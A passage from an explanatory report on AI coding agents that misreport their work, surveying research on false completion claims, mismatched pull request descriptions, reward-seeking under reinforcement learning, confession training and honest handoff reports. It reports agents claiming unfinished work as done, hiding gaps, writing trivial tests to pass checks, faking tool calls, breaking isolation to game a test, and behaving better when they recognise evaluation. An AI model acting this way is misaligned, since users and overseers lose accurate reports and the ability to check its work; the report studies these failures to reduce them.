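| Command line | 5.1 | 26.66% | 1.4 |

Misreporting was about half as common per turn on the command line, although it looks worse there when measured by share. But command-line users tend to hand over larger tasks, so each turn may cover more work.

Command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix of sessions could explain some of the fall in problems and some of the rise in the share of problems that were misreports. When the researchers analyzed the two settings separately, that share still rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant. The safest reading is that complaints about false reports have not fallen as fast as complaints overall, and it is unclear whether they fell at all per turn.

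### When a pull request description doesn't match the code

Pull requests allow a different check, because anyone can compare the description with the change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 23,247 pull requests by five agents in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. The pull requests came from AIDev, the public collection also used in the study of agents' TODO comments.

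They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × length fit + 0.4 × file match + 0.3 × task match

Length fit measures whether the description is long enough for the size of the change. File match measures whether the change touched the kinds of files the description mentions, so a description of new tests scores badly if no test file changed. Task match measures whether the wording suits the type of work, such as a bug fix. The researchers classed a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406, or 1.7%.

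That percentage is rough. Two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand to test the score. About 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches, and it flagged only 55% of the mismatches they had found. The score also measures a much cruder problem than the studies of sessions do. If an agent edits the right files but wrongly says the bug is gone, the score will barely change.

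The researchers sorted 432 mismatched descriptions by hand into eight types, this time including partial mismatches. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that were not in the code, 22.0% understated the change, and 18.8% were placeholders or otherwise incomplete.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the others. GitHub Copilot accounts for much of this difference. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions, and maintainers accepted only 8 of those 234 pull requests. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates work out to about 62% and 82%, a gap of roughly 20 percentage points instead of 52.

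Maintainers may have rejected the code for reasons other than a false description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that in some cases the agent had barely begun, and maintainers would have rejected the pull request whatever the description said. But false descriptions were still associated with rejection after the researchers accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

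The mismatched pull requests that maintainers accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for accepted ones without a mismatch. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but most of that time may have been spent waiting.

### How a description can resemble the code and still be false

Two other studies from January 2026 are more favorable to agents. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used language models to measure how close in meaning each description was to its code change. On one measure, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93; on another, agents averaged 0.83 and people 0.78.

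Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described individual commits better than people did (median similarity of 0.72 versus 0.68) but summarized whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 versus 0.88).

These results are compatible with the mismatches that Gong and colleagues found, partly because Ogenrwot and Businge looked only at merged pull requests. Maintainers never merged 291 of the 406 pull requests with a serious mismatch, so the same filter would have removed most of them. Also, if 98% of descriptions are roughly right, the average will be high even if the other 2% are badly wrong.

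Pham and Ghaleb's comparison for whole pull requests is also limited because it measured how closely the description matched the commit messages, and the agent usually writes both. An agent that makes the same false claim in both places will score well. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not fully capture factual correctness.

Similarity mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same subject. Suppose an agent writes, "Failed payments now retry three times," but a bug makes the code retry forever. The description and the code will look very similar because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary, even though the description is wrong about the number of retries. When Gong and colleagues tried using a similarity model to detect mismatches, it flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the hand-labeled set were correct.

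Many important claims are also about what happens when the code runs, which readers can't verify from the text of a change alone. Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, examined 1,343 pull requests in which agents claimed to make Python software run faster or use fewer resources. In 57.3% of them, the agent supported the claim with reasoning alone or gave no evidence.

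The researchers then ran the code from before and after the change for 82 of these pull requests. A separate agent, which had not seen the claims, wrote the programs that ran the changed code. The new version was faster in 32 cases and slower in 22, with no clear difference in 28. One change was supposed to use ready-made thumbnail images, but it increased the running time from 0.90 to 10.19 seconds in a test folder that also held 500 unrelated files.

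Some of the 50 that were not faster may still have been accurate claims. Some of the agents had promised lower memory use instead of speed, and a test program may not resemble real use. Sehgal and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of the specific improvement each agent had described, such as fewer reads from a file, and found them in 34 of the 82. The sample is small, and the researchers call the results preliminary. But a reviewer who compared the thumbnail description with the code could have found the promised change without learning that it could make the program eleven times slower.

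### What a reader can expect

A reader should expect roughly one in three ordinary reports from sessions like those in SWE-chat to contain at least one claim that is wrong or goes too far. Most individual claims will hold up, and many of the errors will be small. The rate is probably higher for long reviews of many files, since agents in OverclaimBench gave misleading accounts of most of their incomplete reviews. These figures are a poor measure of undisclosed gaps, which are hard to find even with the full transcript.

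Seriously misleading reports are much rarer. The SWE-chat rate is about one session in 55, and Transluce's own is about one in 1,000. If sessions were independent, the chance of at least one such report in 50 sessions would be about 60% at the first rate and 5% at the second. They probably aren't independent, since some projects and ways of working seem to produce far more trouble than others, so a developer's own past sessions are probably a better guide than either rate.

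Whether an error is ordinary or severe also depends partly on what happens to the work. Under Zhang's standard, a false "tests pass" about a small documentation fix is minor, but the same claim about a change to the login system becomes severe if that change goes live. The one-in-three figure therefore matters more than the one-in-55 figure to a reader about to release the code.

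## Why agents overstate, and what training has changed

A reader usually can't tell from a misleading report why the agent wrote it. The agent in the database case may have lost track of what it had and hadn't tested, or its training may have taught it to write as though its work had succeeded. The remedy depends on the cause. A better record of the work would help an agent that had lost track, but might do nothing for one that had learned to report success regardless.

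Most of the argument about why agents overstate concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Smyth and colleagues, who built OverclaimBench, note that graders often give each attempt a single score, so training can reinforce a false sentence along with the good work around it.

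### Possible causes and what they predict

In specification gaming, a model satisfies the measure its developers chose but doesn't do what they wanted. If a grader sees only the final report, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that says the job is done, so the model learns to claim that it finished. If this explanation is right, overclaims should increase with training and be most common where work is hard to check. They should decrease if the grader can compare the report with the transcript.

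In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose every training task was so easy that the model always did the work it reported. "Do the work, then report it" and "report that the work is done" would have earned identical scores, so the model could have learned either. If it learned the second, false reports would appear only when a user assigned something long or tedious. A stricter grader would not have helped on the easy tasks, because there were no false reports to catch.

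An agent may also overstate its progress without being biased toward reporting success. It may have lost details from a long session, or it may summarize badly. If so, it should understate its work about as often as it overstates it, and it should make fewer errors when it has an accurate list of what it did.

### Signs of a pull toward success

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents tend to pursue the appearance of success, which he calls apparent-success-seeking. He bases this mainly on long, difficult projects he gave to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and suspects the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check.

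In one project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". Another agent ran a script to set up new machines, got errors showing that the script had failed, and told Greenblatt the task was done.

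Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain all of this. Agents typically skipped the harder parts, whereas a forgetful agent would presumably skip easy parts too. They usually admitted the gap as soon as Greenblatt asked, so they still had the information. He also set up a check that stopped the agent from finishing until it typed a statement that it had completed a checklist, and it sometimes typed the statement when it was untrue.

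He acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. He often can't tell a bad motive from a lack of skill, and he works near the limits of what agents can do, where he expects more trouble. He doesn't think the agents have a coherent plan to deceive anyone. He also noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. It may have learned in training that running out was risky, which could explain why it stopped early but not why it didn't mention it.

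According to Smyth and colleagues' summary of its 2026 findings, METR says that models "overclaim", documents agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and finds that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks. Both training explanations predict this, because claiming to have done a hard task takes less effort than doing it.

Cheating can also badly distort a score. METR estimates the length of task a model can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to the technology news site eWeek (July 2026), METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range where METR trusts its test. A grader that failed to detect the cheating during training would also count it as success and reward it.

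An agent can cater to a grader without cheating. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reasoned about which tests an evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones and stopped when those passed. Fu cites an example from DeepMind in which an agent tests only that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. That agent could truthfully report that all tests pass, but the report would be almost no evidence that the function works.

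### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Watching an agent work can't show whether it is responding to a grader, because an agent that wants to do good work and one that wants a good score behave the same whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what models believed their graders would reward. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on those beliefs.

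The researchers used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One version learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both versions then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish without it.

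| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward completion | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The honesty of the copy from late in training depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as which of two ways to use to build a list. The grader's influence again tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so training had not just made the model more obedient to everyone.

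A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a second honesty test that is closer to a handoff report. In this test, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The late copy's behavior again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader.

The method has some support from tests on models with a known tendency. Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The grader's average effect on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

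This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on its beliefs about the grader, but it does not explain ordinary overclaims. The copies of o3 had none of the safety training that a released model gets. The documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, since the early copy broke fewer promises after training, whichever set of documents it learned from. The experiment also did not include any handoff reports.

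### The case for ordinary mistakes

Many overclaims could still be mistakes. Some of the mismatched pull request descriptions understated the change, which is hard to explain by a tendency to report success. But about twice as many claimed changes that weren't there, so the errors more often made the work look better than it was.

An agent that delegates work can also make false reports without any motive to do so. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

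Lost context poorly explains most of the OverclaimBench results, though. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent might lose track of a few files and believe it had read everything, but it is harder to lose track of 90% of the material. More capable models in the same family should also be better at summarizing, yet they were no more candid about incomplete reviews. That comparison covered only three Claude models and three GPT models.

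A sceptic can accept all this and still object to the word "seeking", because a model may have learned only that final messages sound finished, much as people learn to end a letter with "Yours sincerely", and may never consider who is grading it. Most evidence from real sessions can't distinguish this habit from a response to a grader, and Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause either. Overstatements probably include many plain mistakes as well as a bias from training toward reporting success, but how training produces that bias is unsettled.

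### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A developer could train several copies of one model, change one thing in each and compare their reports on long assignments. The table lists the predicted effect on overclaims under each explanation.

| Change | Graders rewarded overclaims | Claiming and doing always coincided | Agents lose track |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader compares reports with transcripts, on the original training tasks | Fewer | Little change | Little change |
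| The grader does this on added tasks that agents often leave unfinished | Fewer | Fewer | Little change |
| After ordinary training, the agent gets an accurate list of its actions before it reports | Little change | Little change | Fewer |

The predictions don't fully separate the possible causes of overstatement, because training on accurate reports could also improve an agent's ability to keep track of its work. The list would have to be private, since an agent might report more carefully if it thought the user could see it.

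The method used on o3 could test whether beliefs about graders affect the reports, without repeating the original training. One copy of a finished model would learn that graders reward complete-sounding reports while users want to hear about gaps, and another would learn the reverse. A large difference between their disclosure rates on OverclaimBench would indicate that these beliefs affect the reports, while a small one would make habit or lost context a more likely explanation.

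### Training on tasks that cannot be done

OpenAI had already acted on the grader explanation in 2025. Its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and according to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on infeasible tasks, rewarded the model for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the problem.

A small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a false claim of success fools the grader 40% of the time and earns one point when it does, while an admission of failure earns nothing. The false claim then earns 0.4 points on average, so training favors it. If an admission earns a full point instead, it earns 0.6 points more than the false claim on average, and training favors honesty.

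The developer can award that point safely because it knows the task is impossible. Any claim to have finished must be false, so the grader doesn't need to inspect the work. Rewarding an admission is riskier on ordinary tasks, because the agent might have been able to finish but didn't try.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly argues that models will keep guessing at factual questions as long as the main tests reward lucky guesses, and that adding a few tests that reward admitting uncertainty won't be enough to change this.

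### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the ordinary answer alone and trains the model to write a second, separate report. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
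3. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score has no effect on the score for the answer.

A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

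The confession grader can make mistakes too, so the model could in principle learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier. In their example, a model facing a hard coding problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the task grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Denying the cheating in its confession might also work half the time, but showing exactly how it cheated is easy to do and easy to check. If the confession grader accepts that account more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

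OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, using a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader accepted them, so the model's score rose while its real accuracy fell. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, until they reported nearly all of its failures.

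The argument is weaker when the model can predict which denials will succeed. "I found no problems" is an especially difficult case because checking it can take as much work as checking the original answer. When the model admits a problem, the grader at least knows where to look.

Confessions also tend to fail when the model is confused about its own work. The agent in the database case had misunderstood its own routine, so if it had been asked to confess before the user objected, it might well have repeated that the tables existed.

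The fixed format also has a drawback, since a model may answer the questions it gets and omit a problem that none of them covers. On one test, a later round of training seemed to make confessions worse. The test gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, because a score above 50% would supposedly prevent its release. Barak and colleagues found that most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain why.

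OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. The method reveals bad behavior but doesn't prevent it, so a developer who sees only the ordinary report gets no benefit.

### Setting these methods against the GPT-5.6 result

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after its training on infeasible tasks. In OverclaimBench, they gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% and did not disclose the gap in the rest.

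The result shows that whatever training these models received was not enough to make them disclose gaps in long reviews. The training may still have reduced the rate, but nobody ran o3 on the same reviews for comparison. The OverclaimBench tasks were also of a different kind, since every review was possible to complete. A model could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one.

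Comparing 93.6% with the 4.4% for confessions would be worse, because the two figures have different denominators. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If it broke them in half the cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations. The 93.6% is a share of incomplete reviews only. Of all 300 reviews by GPT-5.6 models, 205 (68%) had misleading reports. OverclaimBench also tested ordinary reports, not confessions. A fair comparison would require asking for a confession after each review and checking whether it disclosed the unread files.

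### What developers measure in their own models

Developers publish system cards describing how they tested a model before release, and some of these cards now cover false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work.

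One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to summarize a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026) reports the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 also misled in 75.5% of its incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The most likely reason for the difference is that a failed test appears in the session as an error, which the model only has to report, while an unopened file leaves nothing in the session, so the model has to work out what is missing. A low rate on Anthropic's evaluation is a reason to trust Fable 5 more when it reports failures it has seen, but not when it claims a review was complete.

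OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover misalignment in general, so the rate of overclaims may have changed by more or less than half. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that monitors are worse at detecting what it is doing, so some of the drop in flags could come from behavior that was harder to detect.

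Newer models can be less honest in some respects. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false, though most coding agents never receive such instructions. These cards also date quickly, and some of the models in them already have successors, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

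Models may behave better when they recognize a test. Fu cites an OpenAI training run, aimed purely at capabilities, in which the model mentioned being evaluated in 2% of alignment tests at the start and 20.6% by the end. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much worse in his own work than their system cards had led him to expect. He thinks this is partly because his projects are unusual and partly because Anthropic fit its models to its own measurements.

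In April 2026, he gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

### The hazards of rewarding honest reports

The obvious next step is to train models on a checker's scores for how honest their reports are, but the models may learn which false claims the checker misses.

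Suppose an agent makes 100 false claims about tests and 100 about how much it reviewed, and the checker catches 95 of the first group and 20 of the second. If training eliminates only the false claims about tests, the number detected falls by 83%, from 115 to 20. The actual number only halves, and the checker misses 80 of the 100 that remain. A developer could notice this by keeping a second, better checker out of training, as OpenAI did when it used a stronger evaluator to expose the false word counts.

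Giving the checker the transcript makes the checker much harder to fool, but it also gives agents a reason to tamper with the transcript. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked Hugging Face's systems while trying to game a test. They expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues, citing METR's account, report that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A harness therefore must keep its records where the agent can't alter them.

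Even a good checker may change only what a model believes gets rewarded. A reward-seeking model that learns to expect honesty checks on coding tasks could write honest reports there and misleading ones elsewhere. METR raised a related concern after evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating was easy to see, but warned that much less visible misbehavior in future models could mean they had learned to evade detection.

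A reward can also go wrong by counting only false claims. If each false claim costs a point and a true one earns nothing, no report can score higher than an empty one. The OverclaimBench results show how this would distort a comparison of models:

| Model | Explicit false claims of full coverage | Gaps left undisclosed | Total misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |

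Of the twelve models, Grok-4.6 has the smallest share of incomplete reviews with false claims, and Opus 5 ranks eighth. Opus 5 ranks first when undisclosed gaps are also counted. Training only against false claims would push models toward Grok's pattern, in which reports contain nothing false but don't tell the user that files went unread.

A reward for disclosure fixes this but can encourage agents to report unfinished work instead of finishing it. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Greenblatt's agents often called it a documented limitation or left it for the future, and some cited time limits that didn't exist. Training on infeasible tasks could plausibly strengthen this habit if the grader can't tell an impossible task from a tedious one. Graders should score an agent that admits skipping half the work above one that hides the gap, but below one that finishes.

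## Writing a handoff report for unfinished work

A coding agent can usually answer questions about its work, but its reports often leave out the answers. The agent therefore has most of the information for a better report when it stops, and a user can ask for it by specifying what the report should contain.

### What a reader can recover from a report

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured this difference with a method they call CTXGAP. An agent worked on 37 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each one it received four instructions in turn: investigate without changing the code, implement a fix, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each step, the researchers did the following:

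1. A model read the full record of the session so far, including the agent's reasoning, and listed facts about the state of the work, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks.
2. The model turned a sample of these facts into questions with reference answers.
3. A fresh reader (the same model without the agent's history) answered each question from the agent's reports alone, then from other material, up to the full record.
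4. A judge model gave each answer full, half or no credit.

The researchers dropped questions that the reader could fully answer from the task description or could not answer at all from the full record. This left 4,799 questions.

| What the reader had | Average length (characters) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
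| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The agent itself scored 93.6% when the researchers asked it directly. The first row may matter most for handoffs, because a person taking over often reads the last message first and may read nothing else.

The gap remained even when the agent fixed the issue, which hidden tests confirmed for 30 of the 37 issues. After the last step in those 30, the reader scored 34.8 points lower with the reports than with the full record, although the agent had just been asked about remaining risks. In one Django session, the agent worked out that if a site used certain custom accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. A reader could not have learned from its reports what would trigger the error.

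A handoff report doesn't need to include every fact from a session. One question asked for the names and purposes of two temporary test scripts, which most developers could do without. But the gap was still 36.1 points among the questions in a sample that two models separately labeled as having answers useful to a supervisor.

Models also wrote the questions and read the reports, so the scores may not match what people would recover from the same reports. When Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same sessions with a different model in every role, the gap was 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7.

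### Why a mention is not enough

Two people examined 195 of the facts that the reader had failed to recover. In their two estimates, 55% and 59% of the lost information was about things the reports mentioned in too little detail, while 42% and 34% was about things the reports never mentioned. The first group was the largest in both estimates, but the margins of error are wide enough that it may be less than half of the total.

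The researchers then tried to repair 99 of the insufficient mentions. Adding another brief mention changed the score by −0.2 points, indistinguishable from no effect. Adding evidence from the session instead raised the score 18.9 points above the version with the extra mention. That gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose the evidence. The gain was 13.8 points after excluding the additions that most resembled those answers.

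A report can be more detailed without being longer. In a separate test, a model with access to the full record rewrote the agent's reports at about the same total length, and the score rose by 8.3 points. When the model was told to focus on the kinds of information that reports usually lose, the gain was 8.5 points, which was not detectably better. Xu and colleagues caution that an agent writing its own reports may not achieve this improvement. Still, the result suggests that agents' reports include some things the reader doesn't need.

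### What to include

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested whether notes help an agent that takes over another agent's work. They interrupted an agent partway through 75 coding tasks and gave the unfinished code to a successor. Some successors received only the code and the original task. Others also received the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed fields.

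The median number of steps (actions and results) successors needed fell by 57% to 59% with the log and by 20% to 46% with either kind of note. Success rates improved less. Notes raised the rate by about 10 percentage points for one of the three successor models, but the gains for the other two could have been chance.

The note with fixed fields had no consistent advantage over the free-form summary. The list below is therefore better used as a checklist than as a form to fill in:

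1. What the user asked for, in terms that someone can count or observe.
2. What is done, and which commit or version contains it.
3. What the agent checked, with the result and the conditions.
4. What is not done, including any checks the agent could not run.
5. What the agent tried that failed.
6. Any shortcuts in the code, and where the code marks them.
7. The next step.

Nobody has tested this list as a whole, and the evidence for the individual items varies.

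Restating the original request in a handoff report is an untested proposal. The argument for it is that unfinished requirements were the largest group of misstatements Yang and colleagues classified, and a reader can't notice a missing requirement without knowing the original scope. The takeover experiment can't show whether restating helps, because every successor received the original task.

The second item has indirect support. In the fixed-field notes, software filled in the changed files and the latest edit from the logs. Harnesses could also add a commit identifier to any report, since copying one requires no judgment. An identifier also helps when the code changes later. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that ties each verified claim to the particular code it depends on. When outside code changes, the agent can sort its old claims into those that still hold, those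 the change affects and those it can no longer settle, which it couldn't do with a note that contains only "tests pass".

Research best supports including details of checks. Adding evidence helped readers in the CTXGAP experiment, and many overclaims begin with a real check that covered less than the agent claimed. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. They present this as a design proposal whose effect on readers' decisions is untested.

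There is good evidence that agents fail to disclose unfinished work, but little evidence about how to fix this. In OverclaimBench, agents did not disclose that their reviews were incomplete in most cases where they were. The study did not test whether a list of gaps changes what readers do next.

Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a report because the finished code contains no trace of them. In CTXGAP, failures made up 16.6% of the lost information, second only to general facts. An automatic classifier judged that reports had failed to convey 89% of this failure information, the highest share of any category. In the takeover experiment, successors without notes needed the most steps when the first agent had already seen a check fail and edited the code in response, leaving the edit visible but not the reason for it.

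A failed attempt is worth including in the report if the next person might repeat it or if it left something behind. The report can leave out other failures. In one session, a command reverted the agent's changes and then crashed. The agent restored the changes from backups, ran the command successfully, and confirmed that nothing was missing, so the next person had little reason to care about the failure.

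The item on shortcuts is also a proposal. With a clear comment at the shortcut, whoever edits that code can tell what is missing and when to delete it. The report should point to the comment for readers who haven't opened the file.

The evidence for including a next step is weakest. Plans made up only 1.6% of the information lost in CTXGAP, and a suggestion can mislead a successor that follows it without checking. One model in the takeover experiment did slightly worse with notes on unfinished tasks than with the code alone. KC and Budathoki warn that notes can do harm if they omit crucial evidence or the successor trusts them too much. They told successors to treat the notes as historical evidence and verify them, which is good advice for people too. A next step should at least come with a reason, so the reader can judge whether to follow it.

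### Three ways to report one test

The plugin for OpenCode initialized with a mock client but then hung in the real program. The wording of a report on it can go wrong in two directions. The first row below follows the agent's actual report, the second is close to the wording Yang and colleagues suggest, and the third is invented.

| Wording | Report |
|---|---|
| Overstated | The plugin should start normally now, without hanging. |
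| Faithful | The plugin initialized with a mock client in 19 ms. I have not started it in OpenCode. |
| Over-hedged | I made some changes that may help with startup, but I can't guarantee that they will work in every environment. Please test thoroughly. |

The agent did the same work in all three cases. The overstated version hedges with "should", but a user would reasonably expect the plugin to start. The over-hedged version contains nothing false, but the user can't learn from it that a test succeeded or which test is missing. The user can learn what to try next only from the faithful version.

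Yang and colleagues propose evaluating agents with sets of reports like this. Each version would get the same credit for the task but a different score for the report.

A blanket hedge fails because an agent can attach it to any report. Suppose an agent ends ten reports with "please test thoroughly", and three of the ten have serious gaps. The reader can either check all ten with equal care or ignore the sentence, and most people will eventually ignore it. Even if the agent used the sentence only in the three bad reports, the reader would still have to find out what was wrong. The bare mentions in CTXGAP have the same weakness.

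Hedges are useful when they apply to something specific. An agent that writes "I think the total is wrong because of rounding, but I haven't confirmed it" tells the reader how much to rely on that explanation without weakening the rest of the report. Corrections should also be specific. The agent that claimed to have updated tooltips in seven locations but had missed a chart button should have kept the locations it did update in its report and named the button it missed. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed useful information.

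### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a required currency argument to `charge()` and update all 12 places that call it. The agent updates eight. The other four are in reporting code, where the data doesn't include a currency. A refund test starts failing after the change, so the agent disables it. The integration suite won't start without a key for the payment company's test service, and the agent doesn't have one.

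The agent could write:

> I added the currency argument to `charge()` and updated the call sites. The unit tests pass. The integration suite needs some environment setup, so could you run it as a final check before release?

Each sentence has some basis in fact, but most readers would take "the call sites" to mean all 12. The unit tests pass only because the agent disabled the one that failed and no test runs the four old calls. "Final check" suggests that only a formality remains. If the user merged this change, the program would fail whenever it reached one of the old calls, and refunds might also be wrong.

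An honest report could read:

> This work is not ready to merge. You asked me to add a required currency argument to `charge()` and update all 12 call sites. I updated the 8 in `billing/` in commit 4f2a91c. The other 4, in `reports/`, still use the old form and will fail when they run. I tried making US dollars the default in `reports/`, but reverted that because two of the reports include invoices in euros. On that commit, 212 unit tests passed, but none of them runs the 4 old calls. As a shortcut, I disabled `test_refund_rounding`, which started failing after my change (it expected 10.00 and got 9.99). I don't know the cause. A TODO above the test gives the failure and the condition for turning the test back on. The integration suite did not start because I have no `PAYMENTS_TEST_KEY`. The next step is to decide where the reports should get the currency, because the 4 remaining calls depend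 on it. After that, the remaining work is to fix the refund problem, turn the test back on and run the integration suite with a key.

This covers all seven items in about 170 words. It starts with the fact that affects the user's decision, so someone who stops after the first paragraph still knows not to merge. The agent says it doesn't know why the refund test fails. A guess about rounding would have sounded more helpful, but it could have led the next person to look in the wrong place.

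Leaving the refund test enabled would have been better still, because everyone who runs the suite sees a failing test, including people who never see the report.

In a chat, where a user may not read five paragraphs, three sentences can convey most of this: "This is not ready to merge. I updated 8 of the 12 call sites, and the other 4 will fail when they run. I also disabled a failing refund test and could not run the integration suite."

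### Records for a later session

An agent that continues the work in a new session usually has no memory of the previous one and relies on files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two failures its engineers saw when agents built large applications this way. Some agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context, leaving a half-built feature with no explanation. Later in a project, an agent would sometimes see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done.

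In Anthropic's remedy, the first session only prepares the project. The agent creates a progress file, where later sessions log what they have done, and a list of every feature the finished application needs. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. One entry required the "New Chat" button to start a new conversation and gave five steps for checking this.

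Because entries on the feature list start as "failing", work that an agent forgets stays marked as unfinished until someone changes the entry. An ordinary progress log shows only the work that someone mentions. If the agent in the worked example had kept a feature list with an entry for each call site, four entries would still have been marked "failing", whatever the agent wrote in its final message.

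The list can still be wrong. The first session may omit a requirement. A later agent may mark a feature as passing without checking it properly, or rewrite the list to match what it built. Anthropic therefore told agents to change only the field that shows whether a feature passes. It stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Anthropic later added a separate agent to evaluate the work.

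A sample file in Anthropic's 2025 documentation uses three states: passing, failing and not started. The third state is useful because a successor can investigate a failing test straight away but needs to plan a feature that nobody has started.

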